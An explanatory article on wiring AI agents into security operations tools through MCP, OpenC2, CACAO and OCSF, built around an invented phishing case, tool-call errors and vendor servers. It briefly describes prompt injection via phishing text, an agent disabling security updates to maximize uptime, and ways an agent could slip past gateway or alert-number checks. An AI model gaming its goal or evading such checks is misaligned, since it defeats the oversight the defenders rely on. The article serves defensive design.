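# Connecting AI agents to enterprise security tools: standards, unreliable tool calls and permissions

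## What an AI agent does with security tools

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks on an organization and responds to them. Its analysts review alerts, the automatic warnings that security software raises when activity looks suspicious, and decide whether an attack is under way and what to do about it. Companies have begun to give part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) running in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Once engineers connect an agent to a company's security systems, it can search logs, look up a computer, disable an account or block a website.

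Interest in these agents comes mainly from the volume of security alerts. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises get more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organizations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports an uninvestigated share of 55% from a survey by Dropzone AI. Only 2% of the organizations surveyed said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone AI sells agents for this work and so has an interest in the number, but its figure is close to Fuchs's.

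### The systems behind an investigation

Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs, the records that computers and applications keep of their activity, in one place. Analysts search these logs, and automatic rules check them and raise alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop and server, records which programs start and what they connect to, and can isolate a machine by cutting it off from the network. An isolated machine normally stays connected only to the EDR system, so that an analyst can investigate it remotely and release it later.

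Identity management systems hold the accounts, check passwords at sign-in, control which applications each account may open, and let an administrator reset a password or disable an account. Firewalls sit between networks and allow or block traffic according to rules about addresses, domains and types of connection. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects the other tools by running prewritten response steps, called playbooks, across several of them.

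An alert usually comes from one of these systems, while the evidence needed to resolve it is in others. SOC staff surveyed for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) most often said that endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team (86%), followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). An endpoint alert may show that a strange program ran on a laptop, but the analyst has to check the identity system's records to learn whether somebody then signed in from abroad with the employee's password. Incident responder Maxim Deweerdt, quoted in the report, says that most teams he works with have engineered their endpoint coverage but only assume that they have identity coverage. An agent is limited by the same gaps because it cannot retrieve sign-in records that nobody collects.

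### From a line of text to an isolated laptop

Programs reach all of these systems through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a system accepts from other software. To isolate a laptop, an analyst clicks a button in the EDR console, while a program sends the EDR system's API a request with the laptop's identifier and a credential showing that the program is allowed to make the request. The reply may report success, a refusal, an error, or only that the system has accepted the request and will process it later.

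A language model only produces text, so it cannot send such a request itself. Engineers therefore give it written descriptions of tools, including each tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request such as `isolate_device(device_id="LT-4471")`. The software around the model recognizes the call, attaches the credential and sends the matching API request. Vendors increasingly offer tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Splunk, for example, has released an MCP server that connects agents with the data in its products. Baez's *MCP and the Agentic SOC* lists role-based access control and tool-by-tool management among the server's features.

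The agent loop repeats this exchange:

1. The software gives the model a goal, the alert and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model outputs either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If the output is a tool call, the software runs it and adds the reply to the text that the model receives.
4. The model produces its next output from everything in that text, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or calls.

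In a given case, the agent relies only on its training and the text that builds up this way. If a reply is wrong or cut short, the agent bases its next call on the faulty reply. An organization can intervene in the loop because ordinary code handles each tool call before it reaches a security system. That code can refuse the call, log it or hold it until a person approves.

Tool calls differ most in how much harm a mistake can do. A read-only call, such as a log search, fetches information without changing anything, so the agent can usually run it again if it goes wrong. A state-changing call alters a system, and someone may have to repair the result. Many state-changing calls in a SOC are containment actions, meant to stop an attack, such as isolating a computer, blocking a domain or resetting a password. Some are easier to reverse than others. A password reset can't be undone. An analyst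 can release an isolated laptop with one command, but the employee may already have missed a day of work.

Read-only access still carries risks. A log search can pull private data into the model's context, and a badly written search can slow the SIEM for other users.

### Fixed playbooks and agents that choose

A SOAR playbook is a program that someone writes before an alert arrives, and it can branch only at the points its author chose. A playbook for phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or plant malicious software) might look up the reputation of the domain in the message, block the domain if the score is bad enough, search for the recipient's device and open a ticket.

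An agent starts from a goal and chooses each call based on what it has just read. Suppose the log search shows that eleven other employees received the same message, and that one of them signed in from an unfamiliar country ten minutes later. An agent can investigate that second employee without being told to, whereas a playbook will do so only if its author foresaw the case. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes the same change in general terms: older software agents relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly, while language models that use tools can carry out long tasks in unscripted settings.

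AI agents extend what security tools can do, mainly in investigation. An agent can write a new query for an unfamiliar alert, combine evidence from several systems and explain what it found, so teams don't have to maintain a separate playbook for every type of attack. In a benchmark study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, SOC analysts investigated faster and more accurately with AI assistance. This is some evidence that such help works, but the study tested people using an AI tool, so it gives little support for letting agents contain threats on their own.

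Replacing a playbook with an agent removes several guarantees. A reviewer can read a playbook before it runs and list every state-changing call it could make, and in what order. This isn't possible for an agent with the same tools, because it may call any of them any number of times, with any arguments its credentials permit. Tests are also a weaker guide to how an agent will behave later. A playbook takes the same path whenever it gets the same inputs and replies, but an agent may not. A small difference in a log line may also change what the agent does.

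The arguments in tool calls also become less certain. A playbook copies the device identifier from a particular field of the alert, but a model writes it out and can produce a wrong identifier in a valid format, which the EDR system would accept. Any text the model is given can also influence its next call, including a sentence that an attacker placed in the phishing message. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

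The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, similarly warns that agents may chain tools "in unanticipated sequences" and so turn minor errors into major ones. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agent would meet its goal as written, without any malfunction, but in a way its designers would have ruled out had they thought of it.

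A playbook fixes which steps are taken but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If it contains a bad rule, it applies that rule to every alert, and a firewall's API can fail to respond to a playbook as easily as to an agent. Teams can also combine the two by letting an agent investigate freely and then start a playbook with a single tool call. The model then decides whether to run the playbook, but the steps of the response stay fixed. For repetitive work, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to also consider other solutions, which may carry less risk than an agent.

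### A phishing alert, call by call

An invented case shows where these differences matter, and later sections use it again. An alert reports that an employee clicked a link in a phishing message. It lists the employee's account, the laptop (LT-4471) and the link's domain. The agent has tools for five systems and makes six calls.

| Order | Tool call | System | Changes state? | One way it can go wrong |
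|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the logs for the account's sign-ins and for other visits to the domain | SIEM | No | The search covers the wrong hours and finds nothing, and the agent takes the empty result as proof that nothing happened |
| 2 | Find the laptop and its device identifier | EDR | No | Two devices have similar names, and the agent picks the wrong one |
| 3 | Isolate the laptop | EDR | Yes | The laptop is asleep, so the EDR system only queues the request, and the agent reports the laptop as isolated |
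| 4 | Reset the account's password | Identity management | Yes | The reply gets lost, the agent repeats the call, and the second reset cancels the temporary password that the help desk has just given the employee |
| 5 | Block the domain | Firewall | Yes | The domain belongs to a file-sharing service that other departments need |
| 6 | Open a ticket | Ticketing system | Yes | The ticket lists the steps that the agent requested, including one that never took effect |

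Calls 3, 4 and 5 are containment actions. Writing the ticket also changes state, though it doesn't contain the threat, and a false record does harm if the next shift relies on it.

The agent isolates the laptop before resetting the password because, if an attacker still controlled the laptop, malicious software there could capture the new password as the employee typed it. Isolation may also cut the employee off from the message that explains the reset. Resetting the password may not remove the attacker, because some applications keep a signed-in session alive after the password changes. An attacker who is already signed in can stay there until someone ends the session.

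An error in one call can also affect later calls. Picking the wrong device in call 2 does no harm until call 3, which takes a colleague's healthy laptop off the network (a false containment) and leaves the compromised one online. The EDR system still reports success because it did what the agent requested. If the isolation works but the password reset fails, the employee's laptop is offline while the attacker still has access to the account, and the EDR system cannot detect that the reset failed.

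A playbook could make the same six calls, and for a simple case it might be the better choice. An agent is more useful when the first search turns up something unexpected. The response then depends on the agent's judgment that the threat is real, and security staff have limited trust in AI to make that judgment. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 49% of practitioners were confident in AI to classify threats without human involvement, 37% to respond to incidents, and 30% to confirm that a threat is real. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year.

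### How many SOCs use agents in late 2026

Figures for AI use in security operations depend heavily on what a survey counts as AI. Crowley's survey, which the training organization SANS Institute published in June 2026, had 444 respondents from monitoring and security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. Those figures cover far more than agents, because an analyst who pastes a log line into a chatbot counts as a user.

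The newest figures specific to agents come from a survey by the security company Flashpoint. In *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, Palmer (2026) reported in October that 25% of the security teams surveyed actively use agents for defense, 20% are running closed pilots, 35% are considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% have no plans. Palmer gives no sample size. A month later, Kelly reported higher numbers from a Dropzone AI survey, in which 39% of respondents have AI in full production in the SOC and 39% use it for autonomous investigations. Both companies sell security products. Flashpoint's figures are more useful here because they separate agents from other AI and active use from pilots.

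Agents that work with little supervision are much rarer. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of the 536 respondents said their organization actively uses AI for cybersecurity, and 7% of those users described their deployment as fully autonomous, or roughly one in twenty of all respondents. The true share across all organizations is probably lower, because the survey included only organizations that were already adopting AI or planning to. The survey also had 14 sponsors, most of them technology or security companies (SANS Institute, 2026).

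Some teams nevertheless let agents make changes. Palmer's list of tasks for teams using or piloting agents includes blocking IP addresses and updating blocklists, as well as largely read-only work, namely retrieving information and prioritizing alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and letting an agent choose which addresses to block on a company's network is hard to describe that way.

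## Choosing standards for data, commands and tool calls

Each call in the phishing case works only if two programs agree on a format, and engineers can standardize event data, response commands and tool connections separately. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives events from different products the same field names. OpenC2 is a small command language for responses, and CACAO is a format for response playbooks. MCP standardizes the connection between an AI application and any tool, including tools unrelated to security. A company can adopt any of these standards without the others, but adopting only MCP leaves its data and commands as varied as before.

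### Common fields for events

Security products record the same event under different names. One identity system may store the address behind a sign-in as `ipAddress` and another as `client_ip`, so a search written for the first finds nothing in the second. In OCSF, every event belongs to a numbered class, such as 3002 for authentication, and the class determines which fields the event must or may have. A sign-in to the phished employee's account could look like this, with several required fields left out for brevity:

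```json
{
  "class_uid": 3002,
  "activity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "time": 1796464800000,
  "user": { "name": "employee7" },
  "src_endpoint": { "ip": "203.0.113.9", "location": { "country": "BR" } }
}
```

Here an `activity_id` of 1 means a logon, and a `status_id` of 1 means it succeeded. If all of a company's identity systems report sign-ins in this form, an agent can find the foreign ones with a single query, without knowing who made each system.

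Someone still has to translate each product's logs into the schema, and OCSF can't prevent a bad translation. If the translation puts the address of the company's own proxy server in `src_endpoint`, every sign-in appears to come from headquarters, and the agent gets a well-formed but wrong answer. Details that have no place in the schema go into a field for unmapped data under the vendor's own names.

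A group of companies that included Amazon Web Services, Splunk, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks announced OCSF in August 2022, and Amazon's Security Lake stores logs in OCSF format. Other large vendors keep their own data models. The tools in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* use field names from Google's Unified Data Model. Microsoft's application card for the Sentinel MCP server lists Microsoft tables, such as `SigninLogs`, that its tool for analyzing user accounts needs to work properly. So an agent that reaches both vendors through MCP can still need two sets of field names.

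### Commands and playbooks

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a language for instructing security products. A command pairs an action with a target, for example `deny` with a network connection. It can also include arguments, such as a start time or duration, and a profile naming the security function that should carry it out, such as packet filtering.

The standards body OASIS set out this architecture in September 2022 and deliberately kept the list of actions closed. The language has about twenty actions, including `query`, `deny`, `contain`, `allow` and `restore`. A vendor can define new targets for its product, but only a change to the language specification can add an action. A program can send a product a `query` about its features to learn which commands will be useful.

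OpenC2 is used to send commands after the hardest part of an agent's work is done. Its designers assumed that somebody has already detected the event and decided to act, that the action is warranted, and that both sides have proved their identity and authority. A command can therefore be valid OpenC2 even if it isolates the wrong laptop.

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is an OASIS format for playbooks that organizations can exchange. A playbook consists of workflow steps: some branch, some start another playbook, and action steps contain commands and name an agent to run them. A CACAO agent need not involve AI and may be an ordinary program or a person.

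An OpenC2 command can fill the command slot of a CACAO step, so the two standards can be used together. In August 2024 OASIS published a draft extension for doing this over different network protocols. A to-do note in the draft left open how the security product's reply gets back to the software running the playbook. That matters for any playbook that isolates a laptop and then chooses its next step based on whether the isolation worked.

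### "Isolate this laptop" in three formats

In OpenC2, the order to isolate LT-4471 could look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "contain",
  "target": { "device": { "device_id": "LT-4471" } },
  "args": { "response_requested": "complete" },
  "profile": "er"
}
```

The profile `er` stands for endpoint response. The argument `complete` is a request for the EDR system to reply when it has finished the command rather than when it receives it, which is useful if the laptop might be asleep.

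A CACAO step adds the surrounding procedure. This one follows the 2024 draft, with shortened identifiers:

```json
"action--isolate": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Isolate the laptop",
  "commands": [
    { "type": "openc2", "command_b64": "eyJhY3Rpb24iOiJjb250YWlu..." }
  ],
  "agent": "oc2-http-api--edr",
  "targets": ["security-category--edr"],
  "step_variables": {
    "__http-endpoints__:value": { "ipv4": ["192.0.2.10"] }
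  },
  "on_success": "action--reset-password",
  "on_failure": "action--call-analyst"
}
```

The long string is the OpenC2 command, encoded so that its punctuation doesn't interfere with the playbook's. The two standards use "target" differently. The OpenC2 target is the laptop, while the CACAO target here represents the kind of security function that receives the command. An engineer who confuses them will look for the laptop's identifier in the wrong place.

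With MCP, the agent's software sends a web request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: isolate_device

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "isolate_device",
    "arguments": { "device_id": "LT-4471" },
    "_meta": {
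      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "soc-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Nearly everything in this request is part of the standard, but the vendor defined `isolate_device` and `device_id`, the two parts that matter most to the employee with the laptop.

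| Format | What it fixes | What it leaves to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenC2 | The action word, the type of target and the status codes in the reply | How the product cuts the laptop off, which connections it keeps open, and which machine "LT-4471" refers to |
| CACAO | Where isolation comes in the response and which step follows success or failure | The software that runs the playbook, and the meaning of any command not written in a standard language |
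| MCP | How the application finds the tool, sends arguments and receives a result | The tool's name, its arguments, its effect and the wording of its result |

Vendors use this freedom to define isolation commands differently. CrowdStrike's *host_contain*, a module for the automation software Ansible, takes a list of CrowdStrike's own host identifiers and a true-or-false value called `contained`. For Google's equivalent, the agent passes an action name such as `isolate_host` as ordinary text to a general-purpose tool. A company that changes its EDR vendor can keep its MCP connection software, but it must retest whether the agent isolates the right machine.

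### An MCP exchange, step by step

An MCP client is the part of an AI application that sends requests to MCP servers. Under the revision of July 28, 2026, an isolation goes as follows:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, its description and a schema for its arguments. The reply also states how long the client may treat the list as fresh, for example five minutes.
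2. When the model outputs a call to `isolate_device`, the client turns it into a `tools/call` request like the one above.
3. A gateway, a checkpoint through which the company sends its agents' traffic, reads the method and tool name in the request's headers. It can forward the request, count it or refuse it without reading the body.
4. The server compares the headers with the body and rejects the request if they disagree. It then checks the arguments and the caller's permissions and sends the matching API request to the EDR system.
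5. The server returns a result, sometimes after a stream of progress messages. If it needs something first, such as a confirmation, it returns a result marked `input_required`. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached.

Without the comparison in step 4, a request could pass the gateway with the name of a harmless search tool in its header while its body orders an isolation. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) assigns this check to the server, so a gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to perform it.

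Every request now carries its own protocol version and a description of what the client can do. A company can therefore run several copies of a server, and any copy can handle any request without knowing about earlier ones. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the tool list to change over time and to depend on the caller's credential, but not to differ between connections or change as a side effect of earlier requests. The list is now easier to audit because an auditor who uses the agent's credential should see the same tools as the agent.

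Some work still spans several calls. A large log search, for example, may need one call to start it and another to fetch the results. The server returns an explicit handle, such as `search_id: "srch_9f2c"`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. When announcing the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued that this often works better than hidden state because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. However, the model may copy a handle incorrectly or confuse two of them, so an agent investigating two employees could fetch the wrong one's search results. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, but this won't catch a mix-up between two searches that the agent is allowed to read.

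The exchange can finish without the laptop being isolated. The result of step 5 is marked `complete` when the server needs no more input, but its text may still read "request queued" because the laptop is asleep. For slow operations, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a task handle, which the client uses to check the task's status until it is done. This helps only if both client and server support the extension and the server can find out from the EDR system what happened.

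### What earlier revisions did

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The first revision was dated November 2024. The March 2025 revision replaced that version's web connection method with Streamable HTTP, the current method. Two more revisions followed in June and November 2025.

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool over the web. It sent an `initialize` request, and the server replied with a session identifier that every later request had to carry. Operators who ran several copies of the server therefore had to route each client back to the same copy and keep a shared store of session data. Servers could also send their own requests to the client over an open connection. Now a server can request something only while it is processing a client's request, so every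 prompt that reaches an analyst results from something the analyst or the agent started.

Old and new versions of the Model Context Protocol will run side by side for some time, and the project's TypeScript development kit can serve both kinds of client at a single address. That is convenient, but clients built for earlier revisions don't send the `Mcp-Name` header, so a gateway that relies on it to block `isolate_device` can't detect those calls from older clients. The company has to refuse older clients or have the gateway read their request bodies.

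Under the 2026 revision, clients can also no longer resume a reply if the connection breaks in the middle of a call, and have to send the request again as a new one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This is risky for calls that change state.

### Who controls MCP

MCP began as an Anthropic project. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification formalized a governance structure with working groups and set support requirements for official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes the new revision as a tighter contract between clients and servers but acknowledges that it breaks existing software.

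The maintainers have promised fewer such breaks. A feature must now be deprecated for at least twelve months before they can remove it, and a proposed addition to the standard can't become final until the official test suite has a matching test. It's reasonable to ask a vendor about these tests, but they cover the protocol, not the vendor's tools, so a server could pass all of them even if its `isolate_device` tool doesn't isolate devices.

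### Closed vocabulary or open catalog

OpenC2 has only about twenty actions, which makes a policy easy to write. A security team can go through the list once and decide, for instance, that `query` may run freely while `deny` and `contain` need a person's approval. The policy still holds when the company buys another product that accepts OpenC2, because vendors can't add their own actions. A reviewer can check a command before it runs by comparing two of its fields against a table.

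This certainty has limits. Vendors can add targets, so a familiar verb such as `set` may apply to something the reviewer has never seen. The reviewer also learns little from the verb about how much damage a command could do, since `deny` can block a phishing domain or the file-sharing service that half the company uses.

MCP has no list of permitted actions, so any server can offer any tool under any name. Vendors could therefore publish tools for case management, cloud inventories and threat research without waiting for a committee. Customers can add tools too. Microsoft, for example, lets security teams turn a saved query into a new MCP tool with a click. Because of this flexibility, a reviewer has to read every tool on every server and repeat the work after each update. Tool names may also clash, since two servers can each offer a tool called `search`.

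General-purpose tools make the reviewer's job harder. When a tool takes the name of an action as an argument, the gateway reads the same header for a harmless lookup as for an isolation. MCP partly fixes this by letting a server mark an argument so that the client copies its value into a separate header, which the gateway can use to tell the two actions apart. Marking is optional, so the company should check whether its vendor does it.

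A team can get some of OpenC2's benefit inside MCP by writing its own small server with one narrow tool for each permitted action, such as isolating a laptop or blocking a domain. The agent has access only to these tools, and ordinary code behind them translates each call for the vendor's API. This takes more engineering work than using a vendor's ready-made server, but it is probably worth the effort for containment, because the list of actions is short and any mistake is serious.

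### How widely companies use these standards

MCP has by far the clearest signs of adoption. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July 2026 that its main SDKs get close to half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are growing rapidly, but they cover every industry and don't measure how many agents are in use, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, whose software analyzes data from running systems, provides better evidence of real use. Its director of AI strategy, quoted in the project's announcement, said that agents make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there.

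There is little comparable evidence for OpenC2 and CACAO. The US National Security Agency has taken part in the work, and David Lemire, a member of its staff, edited the 2024 draft that joins the two standards. The agency's involvement doesn't show that commercial products accept OpenC2 commands, and Google, CrowdStrike and Microsoft each use their own names and arguments in the MCP tools they document. A team connecting an agent in late 2026 will in practice use MCP for tool calls. For that team, OpenC2 is more useful as a model for a short list of permitted actions than as a format to demand from vendors.

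### What the major vendors' servers can change

The vendors' MCP servers differ greatly in what an agent can do through them, and their product names are a poor guide.

| Server | Tools that only read | Tools that change state | Route to isolating a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Security Operations | Fetch cases, alerts, comments, events and data tables | Edit and close cases, add comments, add and delete table rows, run actions in other products | A general-purpose action tool, if the company has connected its EDR system |
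| CrowdStrike falcon-mcp (self-hosted) | Search detections, hosts, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence | Edit firewall rules, policies, exclusions and host groups, release quarantined files, run workflows | No tool for it in the Hosts module, but a workflow could do it |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Search tables, run queries, fetch incidents, assess accounts and web addresses | Help build new AI agents | None in its three main collections |

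Google's server gives an agent the widest range of actions. Most of its tools handle records, but `execute_manual_action` can run any action from any product that the company has connected to Google's SOAR software. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* gives examples such as blocking an IP address, isolating a host, looking up a domain's owner and opening a ticket. The model reads a description that presents this tool as the default when no built-in tool fits. If a user asks for an unfamiliar action, the model is supposed to search the connected products for it before answering that it can't help. This makes the agent more helpful, but also encourages it to look for capabilities it hasn't been told about. Google Cloud notes that the server restricts these actions to open alerts.

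Some of Google's other tools need as much care as those that perform containment. Detection rules can refer to data tables, which may list malicious addresses or exceptions that should not raise an alert. An agent that adds a row to an exception list may suppress alerts about a real attacker, and deleting a row is irreversible. `execute_bulk_close_case` can close several cases at once with the reason "not malicious". A policy that covers only containment would allow these actions.

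CrowdStrike has two servers, one open-source and one hosted. In November 2026 it put the open-source server into maintenance mode, with only security and dependency fixes. CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp* directs most customers to the hosted product, CrowdStrike MCP, which applies the roles a company already manages in CrowdStrike's Falcon platform and records activity in Falcon's audit log.

CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* for the self-hosted server lists 28 modules, 19 of which require write permission for at least part of what they do. But that requirement doesn't reliably show which tools change something, so the reviewer has to look at the individual tools. For example, the module for searching the company's SIEM and the one that runs read-only commands on a host both require write permission.

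The three tools in CrowdStrike's *Hosts* module search for computers, fetch their details, and add or remove tags. None of them can isolate a computer, although the search can show whether one is already isolated. Changing a tag can still affect security, because tags can determine which group a computer belongs to and therefore which policies protect it. The self-hosted server can also start workflows in CrowdStrike's SOAR software, so an agent may be able to isolate a computer if one of those workflows does so.

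By default, the self-hosted server turns on every module and leaves read-only mode off. The `--read-only` option, described in CrowdStrike's *CLI Commands*, removes every tool that changes the customer's data or settings, even one that the operator has put on the list of allowed tools. This option is the obvious choice for a first deployment. If the list of forbidden tools contains a misspelled name, the server won't start, so a typo can't leave a dangerous tool available. In the hosted product, clients find tools through `search_tools` and run them through `execute_tool`, so a gateway can't rely on the tool name alone and needs a different check.

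Microsoft's server is mainly for investigation. Its application card describes collections of tools for exploring data, for triage (deciding which incidents are urgent) and for building agents. Microsoft expects analysts to review the output before acting on it. Despite its headline, Petri's *Microsoft Sentinel MCP Server Now Supports AI-Powered Threat Response Tools* describes tools that fetch incidents and alerts and run searches. Each customer can run the tool that assesses accounts and web addresses at most 500 times a day, far below the daily alert count that Fuchs gave.

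An agent may be able to change a platform through one server even if another server for that platform is read-only. One independent project, *Model Context Protocol for Agentic SecOps*, adds a response server that isolates devices, disables accounts and forces password resets through Microsoft Defender. If an employee connects such a server to the company's agent and gives it sufficient credentials, the agent can take these actions despite the limits of Microsoft's own server. Companies therefore need to control which servers an agent may connect to as well as which tools each one offers.

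Splunk's MCP server has the tool-by-tool management that Baez described, but Splunk searches can change data, because the search language includes commands that write results to a lookup table or mark events as deleted. A tool that runs any search the model writes is not read-only unless the server or the account's role blocks those commands. Palo Alto Networks also offers an MCP server, for its Cortex security products. For either vendor, the evaluator should request the tool list with the credential that the agent will use, then try to make a harmless change with each supposedly read-only tool in a test environment.

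## Defining tools so that the agent calls the right one correctly

Once a company has decided which servers an agent may use, the agent still has to pick a tool from their combined list and fill in its arguments. Its accuracy depends partly on the model and partly on the quality of the tool definitions, and the company can often change those definitions.

### What the model reads before a call

The model chooses a tool by comparing the case so far with each tool's name, description and argument schema, which MCP calls `inputSchema`. A definition may also include an `outputSchema`, which describes the structure of the tool's reply. The model doesn't see the tool's code, so if `isolate_device` also logs the employee out and the description omits this, the agent can't plan for it.

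A definition for the isolation tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "isolate_device",
  "description": "Cuts one computer off from the network, except for its EDR connection. If the computer is offline, the request waits until it reconnects. Use only a device_id returned by find_device.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "device_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^d-[0-9a-f]{6}$" },
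      "alert_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["device_id", "alert_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A tool's description guides the model, and its schema lets ordinary code reject a malformed call. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs. If a value fails the check, the server should return a normal tool result with `isError` set to true and a message that the model can use to correct the call. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error instead, which the client doesn't have to show to the model.

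Models also benefit from knowing what a tool returns. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three open-weight models on a mock business system with 42 tools, which the models called by writing short scripts. Removing the descriptions of each tool's reply lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points for one model and 40 for another, but hardly changed it for the third. The effect may be smaller for an agent that makes one call at a time, because it sees each reply before writing the next call, whereas a script has to name the fields of a reply in advance.

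### Four errors and how they appear in logs

In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, annotators sort failures into choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input and misreading its output. For security work, it helps to divide input errors into wrong targets and misunderstood arguments, since they need different fixes.

| Error | Example from the phishing case | What the log shows | What to compare |
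|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent searches old alerts when it needs sign-ins | A successful call to an unsuitable tool, or no call | The tools called and those an analyst would use for this type of alert |
| Right tool, wrong target | It isolates a colleague's laptop | Success, with a valid device identifier | The identifier and the device in the alert |
| Valid argument, wrong meaning | It gives a local time where the SIEM expects UTC | Success, often with few or no records | The time range the SIEM actually searched and the time of the click |
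| Truncated result read as complete | It reads 100 of 340 sign-ins and reports no foreign ones | Success, with a record count equal to the limit | The records returned and the total number of matches |

All four can appear in the log as successes, so a team that reviews only failed calls will miss them. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. For searches, the team should also log the time range searched, the number of records returned and the total number of matches.

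A call that the agent should have made but didn't is harder to find because it leaves no log entry. The team can detect it only by checking the log against a list of expected steps, such as a sign-in search for every phishing case.

Wrong argument values seem to be more common than wrong tools. *Agent Seer* (2026) evaluated a system that writes test scenarios, including tool calls, from the definitions of seven MCP servers. The system selected the right tools in 77% of records but got every argument right in only 42%. Argument names and types were usually correct. The main problem was the values, particularly for optional arguments whose meaning was unclear. The scenarios were generated for servers such as Git and Redis, so the percentages don't transfer to an agent in a SOC, but the pattern matters because schemas catch wrong names and types better than wrong values.

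The time zone error in the table is a typical example of a wrong value. An employee in Berlin clicks the link at 14:05 local time (13:05 UTC), and the attacker signs in ten minutes later. The agent searches from `2026-12-04T14:00:00`, which the SIEM reads as UTC. The search therefore starts 45 minutes after the attacker's sign-in and may well find nothing.

Truncation is just as easy to miss. If the agent leaves out an optional `limit` argument, the server may apply a default that the model doesn't know about and return, for example, only 100 of 340 records. As with the queued isolation, the MCP result can still be marked `complete`. According to Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference for the July 2026 message formats, that marker only determines how the client parses the result.

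### Two laptops called LT-4471

The alert in the phishing case names the laptop as LT-4471, and the earlier examples passed that name to the EDR system as if it identified a single machine. But LT-4471 may be only a display name. Suppose the IT department set up a second laptop from a copy of the first one's disk and forgot to rename it. A search by name now returns two devices:

```json
{
  "devices": [
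    { "device_id": "d-7c1be4", "name": "LT-4471", "last_user": "payroll2" },
    { "device_id": "d-7c19e2", "name": "LT-4471", "last_user": "employee7" }
  ]
}
```

The agent takes the first one and isolates the payroll laptop. The schema check passes because `d-7c1be4` is a string in the right format, as is the identifier of every other computer in the company. The log entry looks fine too:

```text
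14:22:07 tool=isolate_device device_id=d-7c1be4 alert_id=A-1093 schema=valid result=success
```

A better lookup tool takes everything the alert contains about the device, including the name, the account and the time of the click, and ordinary code compares these with the EDR system's records. The tool returns an identifier only if exactly one device fits:

```json
{
  "status": "unique_match",
  "device_id": "d-7c19e2",
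  "matched_on": ["name", "signed_in_user", "time"]
}
```

If both laptops fit, the status is `ambiguous` and the reply contains no identifier, so the agent has to find more evidence or ask an analyst. The order in which the EDR system lists its devices no longer matters.

The model still has to copy the identifier into the next call and could copy the wrong one, so the `isolate_device` definition above also requires the alert's number. The server can then repeat the lookup for alert A-1093 and refuse to isolate any device other than the match. This follows NSA's advice to check inputs against the context in which the system will use them, as well as against schemas and expected ranges. The refusal shouldn't list other alerts that involve the rejected device, because the agent might then get past the check by changing the alert number.

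This check can slow containment. If the agent discovers that a second employee's laptop is compromised, it can't isolate that laptop under the original alert. Someone, or another tool, has to open a new alert first. I expect most teams would accept a short delay in exchange for fewer false containments.

### Few broad tools or many narrow ones

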